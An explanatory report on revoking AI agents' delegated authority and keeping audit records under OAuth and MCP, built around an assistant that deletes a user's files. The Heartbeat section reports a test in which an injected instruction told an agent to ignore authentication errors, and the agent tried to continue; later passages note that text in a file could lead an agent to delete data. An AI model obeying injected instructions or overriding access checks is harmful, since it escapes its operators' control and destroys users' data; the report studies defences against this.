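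The client can send a tasks/cancel request to ask the server to stop a task. The server acknowledges the request with an empty result, but cancellation is cooperative, and under the Model Context Protocol the task may still end in a state other than cancelled. This rule is reasonable, since a half-finished database migration can be worse than a complete one. However, the acknowledgement proves only that the server received the request.

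### A cut, fences and three verdicts

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what a firm must establish before it can say that withdrawn authority has ended. In its first example, a remote worker program serves two independent sources of authority, A and B. Under A, it has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. These are the usual signs that authority has ended, and all three are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message and the worker can still complete the action.

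When a clean-up agent works for both Maria and her colleague Jonas, shutting it down is the wrong way to end Maria's authority, because that would also stop its legitimate work for Jonas. Leaving it running is risky too, because it could use Jonas's permission to finish Maria's deletions. The agent has to stop all work for Maria, including under Jonas's permission, while continuing its work for him.

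The proposed procedure goes like this:

1. The firm records a cut in a permanent ledger. The cut retires Maria's current grant, so nobody can issue, delegate or widen authority under it. It also fixes the list of services to cover and the list of requests then in transit between them.
2. Each service that can carry out a protected action reads the cut and installs a fence. From then on it rejects any action that relies on the retired grant.
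3. Each service reports its remaining jobs and signs a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before its fence.
4. The services match every request in transit with an outcome. Without this step, two services could both truthfully report that they had no work left while a request was on its way from one to the other.
5. A verifier combines the reports into one verdict.

Work may continue only if a separate, current grant is enough to support it. The firm must then reauthorise exactly the same operation under that grant in a single step, so that the work never relies on both grants at once. If a job needed permission from both Maria and Jonas, Jonas's alone wouldn't be enough.

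The verdict has three possible values:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | No listed service can accept another action under the retired grant | Every service has a fence and has accounted for its jobs |
| Not quiescent | The verifier knows of authority or work that remains | A deletion request is still in transit |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The storage service doesn't answer |

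Waiting never turns either of the last two into success, so a service that stays silent for a week is still indeterminate.

The fences take effect after the cut. If the firm makes the cut at 14:10:00 and the storage service installs its fence at 14:10:20, the service may accept a deletion at 14:10:12, but that deletion needs a receipt. The service must refuse a deletion at 14:10:25.

Whether the 18:00 job runs depends on when the storage service last checks permission. If it checks again at 18:00, the fence stops the job. If its last check was at 14:09, the deletion is already committed under Zhu and Wang's definitions. The verifier could then correctly report that Maria's authority had ended, even though the service would still empty the folder. A firm that wants to stop scheduled jobs therefore has to choose services that check permission when a job runs as well as when they accept it.

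Zhu and Wang tested a reference version on 17 constructed cases, and all produced the expected outcome. In the cases that compared methods, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it, and it acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action. The late action still went through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that used the cut without a fence. The cut with a fence blocked the action in both of its cases, and also in one case with a restarted ledger and one with an out-of-date process. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 records and rejected all 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recomputed the hashes to make them look intact.

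The protocol's designers built these small tests themselves. The tests ran on local software without any outside provider, and the "actions" were harmless log entries. The results support the argument that the fence makes the difference, but they don't show that a commercial storage service would install one, or how long a real shutdown would take.

### Authority that needs a heartbeat

A fence works only after the service has received the order to install it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working when no message arrives. A parent agent signs a short statement, the heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each agent below it must include a recent heartbeat whenever it authenticates to a service. The service checks the signature with the parent's public key, which it stored earlier, and checks the heartbeat's age with its own clock. When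 the firm stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and every agent below it soon loses access without anyone having to contact the service.

The longest that an agent can keep its access is:

```
longest survival = validity window + heartbeat interval + clock error
                 = 30 s + 10 s + 1 s
                 = 41 s
```

Suppose the assistant sends the clean-up agent a heartbeat at 14:10:00 and the firm stops the assistant right after. The service counts time in ten-second intervals and accepts a heartbeat from the current interval or any of the three before it. The last heartbeat therefore works until 14:10:40, or until 14:10:41 if the service's clock is a second slow. At 20 calls a minute, the clean-up agent could make about 14 more calls in that time.

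Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by dividing 3,600 seconds by 40, which assumes one-hour tokens that services never look up. With five-minute tokens, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A service that looks up tokens and stores replies for 30 seconds would do slightly better than heartbeats while the network works. Heartbeats have the clearest advantage when the network fails. Deochake argues that OAuth lookup lets agents continue when the authorisation server is unreachable, but whether it does depends on the operator.

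In a test with five GPT-4o-mini agents, the researcher stopped the program that coordinated them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test, and the tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds, within that configuration's 20-second limit, and none after that. In another test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The agent tried, but all ten of its calls failed.

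The main drawback is that a network fault looks the same as a withdrawal. If no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, legitimate agents stop too. Occasional losses matter less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. The 40-second bound also depends on accurate clocks, and a service whose clock is 30 seconds slow could accept an agent for 70 seconds. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until somebody tells every service to reject that key.

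Withholding heartbeats would not stop the 18:00 job either. The clean-up agent and the assistant need a fresh heartbeat only to authenticate, and a service that has already accepted the job can run it without them.

### Withdrawing one of several permissions

When two people have authorised the same agent, the firm must work out who should lose access before it sends any revocation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one party to another. If either of two grants is enough, removing an arrow should cut off exactly those agents that no longer have any path back to an original source of authority:

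```
agents to cut off = agents reachable before the withdrawal
                    minus agents still reachable after it
```

Suppose Maria's assistant and Jonas's assistant have both authorised the clean-up agent, which has authorised an archiving agent. If the firm withdraws only Maria's delegation, both the clean-up agent and the archiving agent should keep their access, because Jonas's delegation still stands. A system that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would cut off both. A company that revokes only the agents in its own records can miss an agent at another company whose only authority came from the withdrawn delegation.

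When the firm withdraws several delegations at once, it has to remove all of them before it calculates what authority is left. If it withdraws Maria's and Jonas's together but calculates the effect of each separately, each calculation still includes the other path, so the firm revokes nobody's authority.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on recorded workflows from LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which gave 500 records. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The software verified the correct set of agents in all 500 records and preserved access in 320 cases where revoking everything below would have removed it. The 20 repetitions make the sample less varied than its size suggests. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations, so its answer is exact only for those the checking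 service has already received.

Allowing the clean-up agent to stay active doesn't settle which of its jobs may continue. If Maria's deletions are still in its queue, it could carry them out because the agent itself is still properly authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore record which grant each job relies on and require a new authorisation before the job can switch to another grant.

### What the system has to remember

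To apply either method, a system must record where each agent's access came from, as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that has scheduled a data export. In the first case, a company has authorised Agent 1, which has authorised Agent 2 to run the export. In the second, the company has also authorised Agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both cases, so a list of current permissions looks the same. When the company withdraws Agent 1's grant, the export must stop in the first case but may continue in the second.

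Choi and colleagues prove that a system without revocation needs to store about one bit per agent for each permission, while a system with revocation may need about the square of the number of agents in bits, because any agent might have authorised any other. For 1,000 agents, that means roughly a million bits instead of a thousand. An ordinary database can easily store this much (about 125 kilobytes), but a token or a short summary in a language model's memory can't hold it all.

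The experiments also suggest that language models shouldn't keep this record themselves. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models 16 pairs of cases, each with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right in zero to two pairs. When also given a trusted decision about the request, they succeeded in 15 or 16, which is unsurprising because they only had to repeat the decision. In separate tests, models sometimes answered wrongly even from memories that contained enough information to pass the researchers' checks. It would be safer to keep the grants in a ledger outside the agent and have the service check the ledger before acting.

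### A delivered revocation may not be in force

Even if the firm revokes the right grants, it can mistake delivery for completion. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
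| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started to refuse access and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | No protected action has gone through during a set observation period |

A gateway here is a program that checks calls on their way to a tool. Under this outcome contract, revocation is complete only when there is evidence of C0, of C4 at every gateway, and of C5 from the services where the actions would take effect. Evidence up to C3 can't be enough, because it would be the same whether every gateway had applied the revocation or one had never received it.

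To test this, the researchers set up 16 cloud machines with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Keycloak, a widely used identity server, sent both receivers a signed message that a session had ended. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the message, but its four gateways still accepted 112 of the 225 test calls, and the services carried them out. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a separate set of machines. When the connection was open, no calls got through.

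The experiment shows that a sender can receive every normal sign of success while half the system fails to apply the revocation. The 112 calls don't measure how often such faults occur, because the researchers had assigned that number to the blocked gateways.

Another test used an agent that chose its own next steps in ten file and database tasks, each run twice. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. When it stopped at a receiver and never reached the gateways, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

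Liu, Yu and Zhang also built a monitor that checks for all six stages. In an audit of eight constructed cases, it never wrongly declared a revocation complete. A rule that stopped at C3 made that mistake seven times, and one that stopped at C4 made it five times. But the monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period that somebody has registered, so it can't detect a forgotten gateway.

### When a firm can guarantee an end

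These designs make it possible to say when a firm can achieve deterministic revocation. The conditions are demanding:

- The firm knows every service that could act under the grant, including those that other agents brought in.
- Nobody can issue or extend authority under the grant after the withdrawal.
- Each service checks current authority, enforces a fence or applies an expiry at the point where an action takes effect.
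- The firm can account for derived tokens, queued jobs and requests in transit.
- Clock error has a known limit, and a service that can't get fresh information refuses to act.

The last condition is necessary because no message can force an unreachable service to stop. Zhu and Wang's procedure avoids declaring success too early, but it can't guarantee a result by any particular time, since a service may stay unreachable indefinitely. Heartbeats and expiry set a time limit, but only where the service asks for a credential. A firm that needs a guaranteed deadline for the whole task must combine these limits with checks on accepted work.

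The deadline for the whole task is that of the slowest service. Here is how it might look for Maria's firm:

| Remaining authority | Latest possible action |
|---|---|
| The assistant's deletions, with a lookup at every call | 14:10 |
| The assistant's other calls, with five-minute tokens | 14:15 |
| The clean-up agent's one-hour token | 15:08 |
| The storage service's job, without a new check | 18:00 |
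| An outside service with no check, fence or expiry | Unknown |

The bottom row makes the answer for the whole task "unknown", however quickly the others stop. Zhu and Wang prove that better monitoring alone can't fix this. If a service reveals nothing about its pending work and can't block it, an outsider would see the same evidence whether the service had no work left or one last deletion waiting, so no verifier could reliably tell the two cases apart.

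A firm might put such a service behind its own gateway and refuse new calls there. That would stop further requests from the agent, provided no other route existed, but it wouldn't remove jobs the service had already accepted. To prevent those, the firm would also have to keep agents from scheduling work on the service.

### Stopping is not undoing

Even a perfect revocation at 14:10 would not bring back the forty files deleted at 14:05. Zhu and Wang treat reversal as a separate task that needs its own authority, and their verdict does not cover whether it has happened. To recover the files, the firm would need a backup and somebody with permission to restore it. Some actions cannot be reversed. If the assistant had sent the drafts to an outsider, the firm could delete its own copies but couldn't make the recipient forget what was in them.

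The firm should find out what work is still pending before it begins repairs, or at least keep the backup where none of the remaining jobs can reach it. If it restores the files at 14:30 without finding the job scheduled for 18:00, and puts some of them back in the temporary folder, the storage service will delete those again.

Restoring the assistant could also return authority that the firm had just withdrawn. If the vendor responds to the incident by reinstalling last week's version, the restored copy may contain a stored credential or an old record of approval. Zhu and Wang, in their work on self-modifying agents, would give the restored copy a new identity and require a new authorisation, even if its code were identical to the old version's.

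## Audit records and how long they are kept

To find out why the files disappeared, rather than just restore them, the firm depends on what the programs recorded at the time. Maria's token is of little use. The authorisation server issued it at 14:00, before the first deletion, so it would look the same whether the assistant had deleted forty files or none.

### From token to evidence

A token records what an authorisation server permits until a certain time. A log entry is one system's report that an event took place, such as the deletion of draft-03 at 14:05:12. An audit trail is a set of entries, often from several systems, that an investigator can connect to trace a task from start to result. Any of these becomes evidence when somebody uses it to support a claim. Its value as evidence depends on who wrote it, what they could observe and whether anyone could have changed it since.

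The firm could archive its tokens, since an expired token can still prove what the authorisation server permitted. It would also have to archive the public keys that verify the tokens' signatures, because authorisation servers replace these keys from time to time. But *No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 4)* points out that a token doesn't necessarily show which version of a policy authorised the decision or what context led to the tool call.

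A log entry that gives only a tool's name, a time and a user ID is some evidence that a program used Maria's access to call the delete tool at 14:05. But it can't show which file the program deleted or what led to the call. Archestra's *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like* argues that such an entry is not evidence, since the client has discarded the inputs, the outputs and the conversation by the time anyone asks, but this slightly overstates the problem.

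### What OAuth and MCP require

Neither OAuth 2.0 nor the OAuth 2.1 draft requires anyone to record what a client does with its token or sets a retention period for such records. Both leave logging to whoever runs each service.

MCP goes a little further, as its rules on tools recommend that clients "Log tool usage for audit purposes" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is a SHOULD, so a client can conform without doing it. The same page requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but not to log calls. MCP's authorisation rules don't require tool calls to be recorded either, and they set no retention period.

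An MCP server can therefore delete forty files, record nothing, and still follow the specification completely. The only recommended record is on the assistant's side, and it is the assistant's behaviour that is in question. If the assistant is a desktop program, that record may exist only on Maria's laptop, where reinstalling the program could erase it.

The July 2026 revision also deprecates Logging, a feature that servers use to send diagnostic messages to clients. Logging was never an audit trail, and under the new rules a server may send these messages only if the client asked for them in its request. The Model Context Protocol's suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, or, for local servers, the program's error output, which is lost unless the host saves it.

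The "auditable authorization trail" described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for enterprise-managed authorisation covers grants of permission but not the calls made under them. MCP's security guidance also recommends that servers log each request for wider permission, with an identifier that links related entries. These logs would record how the assistant got permission to delete, but not the deletions themselves.

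In March, the Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* (2026) listed audit trails among the problems enterprises face, and the maintainers expected most of the solutions to be extensions. By August, most of the enterprise work had arrived as improvements to authorisation, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026). The Model Context Protocol's priorities, updated on 16 November, include no deliverable for audit records, and the next release is due on 30 March 2027. One working group is writing a sample audit logger for interceptors, which inspect or change messages in transit. In April, the Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* still listed the underlying proposal as a draft.

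The IETF draft on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues is much stricter. It requires deployments to produce durable, tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions and of what followed when access changed. But deployments keep these logs "according to the security policy of the deployment", so a firm whose policy is to delete logs after a week would comply.

### The records behind the forty deletions

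To reconstruct what happened to Maria's folder, the firm needs five records, and no single party holds them all:

| Record | Who holds it | What the firm can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: what the approval page showed and what Maria approved | The firm's authorisation server | Whether she knew that "files:write" included deletion |
| Token issue: the token's ID, user, client, scope and times | The firm's authorisation server | Which approval the calls relied on |
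| Instructions and steps: Maria's request, the files the assistant read, its plan, the model version | The host, which the assistant's vendor may run | Whether she asked for deletion, the assistant misread "tidy", or text in a file misled it |
| Tool calls: each tool's name, arguments and result | The MCP server, and perhaps the MCP client | Whether the assistant asked to delete the files or the MCP server turned "move" into "delete" |
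| Storage entries: what changed, when, and under which account | The storage service | Whether the files were really deleted, and whether some other program did it |

When the firm deletes the grant at 14:10 to cut the assistant off, it may also destroy the record of Maria's consent, because some systems store approvals only in the grant. A firm should therefore check that its authorisation server also logs approvals, along with the text of the consent page.

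The record of the assistant's steps can show what the model received and what it wrote, including any reasons it gave. Those reasons may not be what caused the deletion, so the inputs are usually better evidence than the model's explanation.

*Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026), a paper for the foundation that oversees MCP, proposes a more detailed record of each call. At a minimum, the record would include the full delegation chain, the policy decision and the rule behind it, and, where relevant, the version of the data. The version would matter here if Maria had edited draft-03 that morning, because the backup might contain only the previous day's text. The paper also points out that a call refused at a gateway never reaches the tool, so the gateway needs its own log. Without one, the firm wouldn't know if the assistant had tried and failed to delete another two hundred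 files.

### Connecting the records

The five records are useful together only if the firm can match them. MCP has an optional field for this. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the name "traceparent" for an identifier in the W3C Trace Context format, which web services already use to follow a request from one program to the next. If the host creates one trace ID for the whole task and every program passes it on, the logs could look like this (with the ID shortened):

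```
Authorisation server  14:00:00  ISSUE   user=u-4821 client=tidy-assistant

token=9f3c71
Host                  14:04:40  PROMPT  user=u-4821 trace=0af76519
MCP server            14:05:12  CALL    delete_file /projects/alder/draft-03

token=9f3c71 trace=0af76519
Storage service       14:05:13  DELETE  draft-03 user=mcp-files

trace=0af76519
```

The token ID connects the call to the approval, and the trace ID connects it to Maria's prompt and to the deletion. The MCP server's entry is the only one with both, so it links the other records. If the MCP server kept no log, the firm could still match the prompt to the deletion by trace ID, but it couldn't show which token the assistant had used. The trace ID also makes the shared account "mcp-files" less of a problem if the MCP server passes the ID to the storage service and the service logs it. MCP can't require a service that doesn't use the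 protocol to log the ID.

Other identifiers in MCP work less well. A request ID must be unique only among the sender's pending requests, so a client can reuse "17" in every task. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must resend the call under a new ID, and one intended deletion may leave two entries that look unrelated. The client supplies its own name and version, and the Model Context Protocol warns that nobody verifies them. The client also supplies the trace ID, so a malicious client could copy one from somebody else's task.

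Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* recommends a similar method for agents that use outside services. A firm attaches a stable ID for the agent's run to the approval request and includes it in the calls that follow. In the paper's example, the firm can link a user's consent to connect Google Drive, the scopes she granted, when the agent fetched a token, and the file it opened. Auth0 sells the service that stores and supplies the tokens. Its logs can show odd patterns, such as repeated token refreshes at night, but the record of the opened file has to come from Google.

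A trace should not replace the log. Nwodo and Garg explain that monitoring systems typically keep only a sample of traces, and only briefly. If the firm kept one trace in ten and recorded the whole tidying task as a single trace, the trace covering the forty deletions would have a 90% chance of being discarded. Nwodo and Garg recommend writing the trace ID into a separate, lasting record of every call.

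### A complaint after seven months

Suppose that on 1 July 2027 a customer complains that the deleted drafts included work it had paid for. How much the firm can still find depends largely on settings that nobody may have changed. Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID are identity providers, CloudTrail records activity in Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace store files for many firms. Their documentation gives these default periods:

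| Log | Default retention | When an entry from 1 December 2026 expires |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID sign-in and audit logs, free edition | 7 days | 8 December 2026 |
| Entra ID sign-in and audit logs, paid editions | 30 days | 31 December 2026 |
| Okta System Log | 90 days | 1 March 2027 |
| CloudTrail event history | 90 days | 1 March 2027 |
| Microsoft 365 standard audit log | 180 days | 30 May 2027 |
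| Google Workspace logs of Drive files and OAuth tokens | 6 months | 1 June 2027 |

None of these entries would exist on 1 July. CloudTrail's event history might never have included the deletions, because it covers only administrative operations. Amazon records the deletion of individual stored files only for customers who turn that logging on. The MCP server's log has no standard retention period, since the server's developer decides whether to keep a log.

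Maria's conversation may outlast the other four records, because many chat applications keep conversations until the user deletes them. The firm could then prove that she typed "tidy" but have no record that anything was deleted. If only the storage entries survived, the firm would know which files it had lost but not why. Keeping one of the five records for years is of limited value if the others expire after a month, so the firm should set one retention period for all five.

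In this case the firm knows on 1 December that something went wrong, so it can copy the logs that day and ask the vendor and the storage company to preserve theirs. Preserving logs in time is harder when the harm goes unnoticed. The intrusion in the Salesloft Drift theft began in March 2025. An investigator who started on 20 August, the day of the revocation, with 90 days of logs would have had nothing from before 22 May.

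Most large services let customers export their logs or pay to keep them longer. Microsoft, for example, keeps many file records for a year under its more expensive licences. Neither option recovers expired entries, so the firm must choose before it knows which records it will need.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act has three provisions on logs, which apply only to high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in some regulated products.

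- **Article 12** requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again for logs under its control.

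Other law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

An assistant that tidies project folders is unlikely to be high-risk, so Maria's firm would probably have no duty under these articles. If the assistant ranked job applicants instead, the firm would have to keep its logs, but if it kept them for exactly six months, it could delete them on 1 June, a month before the complaint. The duty also covers only logs "under its control", and the firm doesn't control the vendor's record of the conversation or the storage company's log. The Act lists specific fields only for remote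 biometric identification. For other systems, the logs have to help identify risks and monitor operation, but it is unclear whether that means keeping every tool call with its arguments.

Financial rules can be much more demanding. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many business records for three or six years. A broker that stores them electronically must either prevent anyone from altering them or keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must include, where applicable, the identity of the individual responsible and allow the broker to recreate the original. If the forty files had been a broker's order records, a system that met this rule could have restored them. However, the rule dates from a time when a person usually made the change, and the name "mcp-files" does not identify an individual.

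### The costs of keeping more

Storage is rarely the main obstacle. Suppose that an agent makes 20 calls a minute all day and that each record takes up 5 kilobytes:

```
20 calls × 1,440 minutes × 5 kB = 144 MB a day, or about 53 GB a year
```

At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a year's records would cost about $1.20 a month to keep, though making them searchable costs more. If the log included the files themselves, at one megabyte each, a year's records would take up about 10.5 terabytes, so it makes sense to log a hash of each file and keep the contents in the backup.

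The bigger problem is that logs can expose private information. A full record of the assistant's work contains Maria's messages, her colleagues' names and anything the assistant read, perhaps including a letter about somebody's illness. It may also contain passwords that a user typed into a prompt, or tokens that still work. Copies can spread further than the firm expects. The July revision of MCP lets a server choose arguments to be copied into web request headers, where load balancers and proxies can read them and may log them too. The protocol advises servers not to do this with passwords, tokens or personal data.

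Nwodo and Garg recommend removing or replacing sensitive arguments before they reach the log. This protects people but can also remove details needed for an investigation. The customer in July couldn't tell from "delete_file [redacted]" which file was deleted. The firm could instead store a hash of the path, made with a secret key. An investigator who has the key and suspects that draft-03 is missing could then hash that path and look for a match. A thief who has only the log would learn very little.

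The firm may also have to delete data it has collected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and people can ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions that include legal claims. The regulation sets no general retention period. A firm that regularly receives complaints within a year has a good reason to keep its records of deletions for a year, but the possibility of needing data one day is a weak reason to keep every conversation for six years.

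Maria's firm should keep all five records for every call in a task for thirteen months if any call deleted, shared, sent or otherwise changed something. It could keep them for thirty days if the agent only read. When a task includes a change, the records of what the agent read may help explain it, for instance if an outsider's text in a file caused a deletion.

### Tamper-evident logs and signed receipts

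Whoever runs a server can usually edit its log. If a bug in the MCP server had caused the deletions, its operator would have a motive to do so before the customer's lawyers asked for a copy. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets others detect it. In the simplest design, each entry is hashed together with the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1, entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2, entry 3)
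```

If the operator changes entry 1, then h1, h2 and h3 all change. Others can detect this only if somebody outside the operator's control already has a copy of h3. Otherwise the operator can recalculate the whole chain unnoticed. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party. Amazon offers a related check for CloudTrail logs that a customer saves to storage. Every hour it issues a signed file with hashes of the recent logs and a link to the previous signed file.

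If the MCP server sends out a hash of its log on the hour, its operator has until 15:00 to rewrite an entry made at 14:05 without leaving a trace. Sending the hash every minute would reduce that time to about a minute.

Long logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The operator can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, instead of the whole log. The storage company could prove that it had logged the deletion of draft-03 without revealing its other customers' entries.

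Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain, so the usual way to meet the duty to delete is to keep personal details outside the chain and include only a hash of those details combined with a random value. When deletion is due, the firm deletes the details and the random value, and the chain still verifies. Without the random value, someone could guess short details such as a user ID and check each guess against the hash.

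A signed receipt gives another party a copy of the evidence. The storage service could sign a statement that it deleted draft-03 at 14:05:13 at the request of "mcp-files", and return it with the result. The firm could keep this statement after the service's own log had expired, and the service's operator couldn't plausibly deny that the service had made it. The receipts in McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), by contrast, record who took part in a delegation rather than what anyone did.

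Neither method can show that an entry was true when written. If the MCP server logs "move" while sending "delete", the hash chain will preserve the false entry. A signature proves only that someone with the key signed, so a thief with the key could produce valid receipts. An intact chain can also be incomplete, because a server can leave an event out before computing any hash.

To find missing entries, the firm has to compare logs from parties that don't control each other. If the MCP server's log lists forty deletions and the storage service's log lists forty-one under the account "mcp-files", either the MCP server failed to log a call or another program used its account.

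## Whether to extend OAuth, add to it or replace it

Existing standards would let Maria's firm name the assistant in its tokens, withdraw access faster and keep better logs. Identity specialists disagree about whether this is enough for agents in general. Some think the main task is to apply existing practice consistently. Others want to extend OAuth for work that runs unattended or involves several companies. Still others want to add a legal layer on top of OAuth or replace it with a different protocol.

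### Applying existing practice consistently

In a September 2026 article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata argues that MCP authorisation is an application of established OAuth principles, not a new architecture. Even long unattended tasks are familiar, because firms have run background jobs with delegated access for years. Agents make such jobs more common and more visible. On this view, a firm can extend its existing processes for managing clients and credentials.

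The best evidence for this view is that developers rarely follow existing practice. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A better protocol wouldn't help developers who publish working keys, and another survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

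Tabata covers how programs find, trust and renew authorisation, but not which records to keep of their actions or how to stop work they have delegated. A firm could meet those needs with ordinary logging and job-management software, though no OAuth rule would require it to. The foundation also oversees MCP, so it has an interest in the conclusion that MCP needs no new architecture.

### Extending OAuth beyond one organisation

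According to South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present. For example, an assistant might look up a customer, update a project plan and search an internal knowledge base, all under the same identity provider. But if it also needs an outside market research service, that service has no shared basis for trusting the firm's identifiers. The firm can verify its own software because it controls the machines, but an outsider can't inspect them.

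South also expects difficulty with agents that work unattended or serve several people at once. Agents that operate websites through a browser are harder still, because they bypass the controls on APIs.

Most of South's remedies extend existing standards. One is a proposed extension to SCIM, which firms use to create and remove employees' accounts at other services. It would give each agent its own record, with an owner and group memberships. When the firm retired an agent, it would delete the record, and every connected service would have to remove the agent and its permissions. This would help Maria's firm find out who owns an agent and remove its access everywhere.

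Another extension, the Agent Authorization Profile, adds token fields for the agent, its task and its delegation chain. Prakash, who designed a competing protocol, thinks the profile is the easiest option to migrate to for organisations that already use OAuth. Projects that directly address identity across organisations, such as MCP-I, are at an early stage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the critical question for them is whether different organisations' policies can work together.

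South's dividing line works better for access than for accountability. Even if Maria's firm runs every server, a shared account can keep her name out of the storage log, and a job scheduled for 18:00 can outlast its token. South acknowledges part of this, noting that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it.

The OpenID Foundation publishes some of the standards the paper recommends. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, supported the paper by contributing the author's time.

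### Adding a legal layer

*Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, argues that better protocols can't settle who is legally responsible. A valid token shows that the firm's authorisation server approved the assistant, but not whether the employee who set up the connection had legal authority to do so, or who is liable for the result. The paper calls this the legal attribution gap.

Its proposed remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would link every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Each system would also have smart legal instruments, which are legal terms that software can evaluate when the agent acts. These could take account of the legislation and court decisions then in force. For example, if the firm's contract with a customer prohibited deleting paid work, an instrument could block the deletion of draft-03 and record why.

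AULA's strongest point is that an outsider could find the responsible party without the firm's help. This would matter most when an unknown company's agent causes harm. The paper also argues that strict liability, which applies even without fault, would discourage firms from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

The law may be able to cope without such a system. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument without needing a registry. But the customer already knew which company to sue, which may not be true when several companies' agents work together.

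A registry would also be least useful against operators who never register. The paper lists participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and its open questions include the protocol specification, the threat model and practical testing. AULA's designers wrote the paper and want governments to adopt something like AULA.

### Do OAuth's assumptions fail for agents?

Arguments for going beyond OAuth often start from what its designers took for granted. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth presumes that a user consents at the time and that authority passes from one client to one resource server. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, adds that developers of traditional software know in advance which services it will call and which permissions it needs. Put together, the argument runs like this:

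1. OAuth assumes that a user is there to consent when software uses her access.
2. OAuth assumes a single hop, from one client to one resource server.
3. OAuth assumes predictable software, so that approving an application comes close to approving what it will do.
4. Agents work unattended, pass tasks to other programs and choose their actions as they go.
5. OAuth therefore can't make agents accountable.

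The premise about consent describes a common use of OAuth, but the standard allows others. Since 2012, refresh tokens have let software keep its access after the user leaves, and the client credentials grant involves no user at all. A backup program can copy files every night for years after a single approval and still be doing what the user approved. Maria's assistant may have a completely different task next month, and a refresh token would extend its access without a new decision from her. The changing task is more of a problem than her absence. Asking her each time would not solve it, as *AI Identity* doubts that approvals through CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents.

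OAuth can support several hops, because token exchange lets one service obtain a token for the next and record who is acting. *AI Identity* accepts token exchange as a remedy for impersonation but says a gap remains in longer chains. No production-ready standard lets every service trace the authority back to a person, and services have no shared vocabulary for checking that each step narrowed the permissions. Since that paper appeared in April, the IETF has approved identity chaining, which carries the user's identity between companies but needn't carry the agents', so OAuth can't yet prove to every service who took part.

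Predictability is the most convincing of the three assumptions, although OAuth has never checked what software does with its access. Developers could always rewrite an application after users approved it, and older clients also had bugs that deleted files. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that in conventional systems, the code determines which programs call which, and developers keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent, by contrast, decides its steps from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. A sentence in one of Maria's drafts wouldn't normally make a backup program delete the folder, but it might make her assistant do so.

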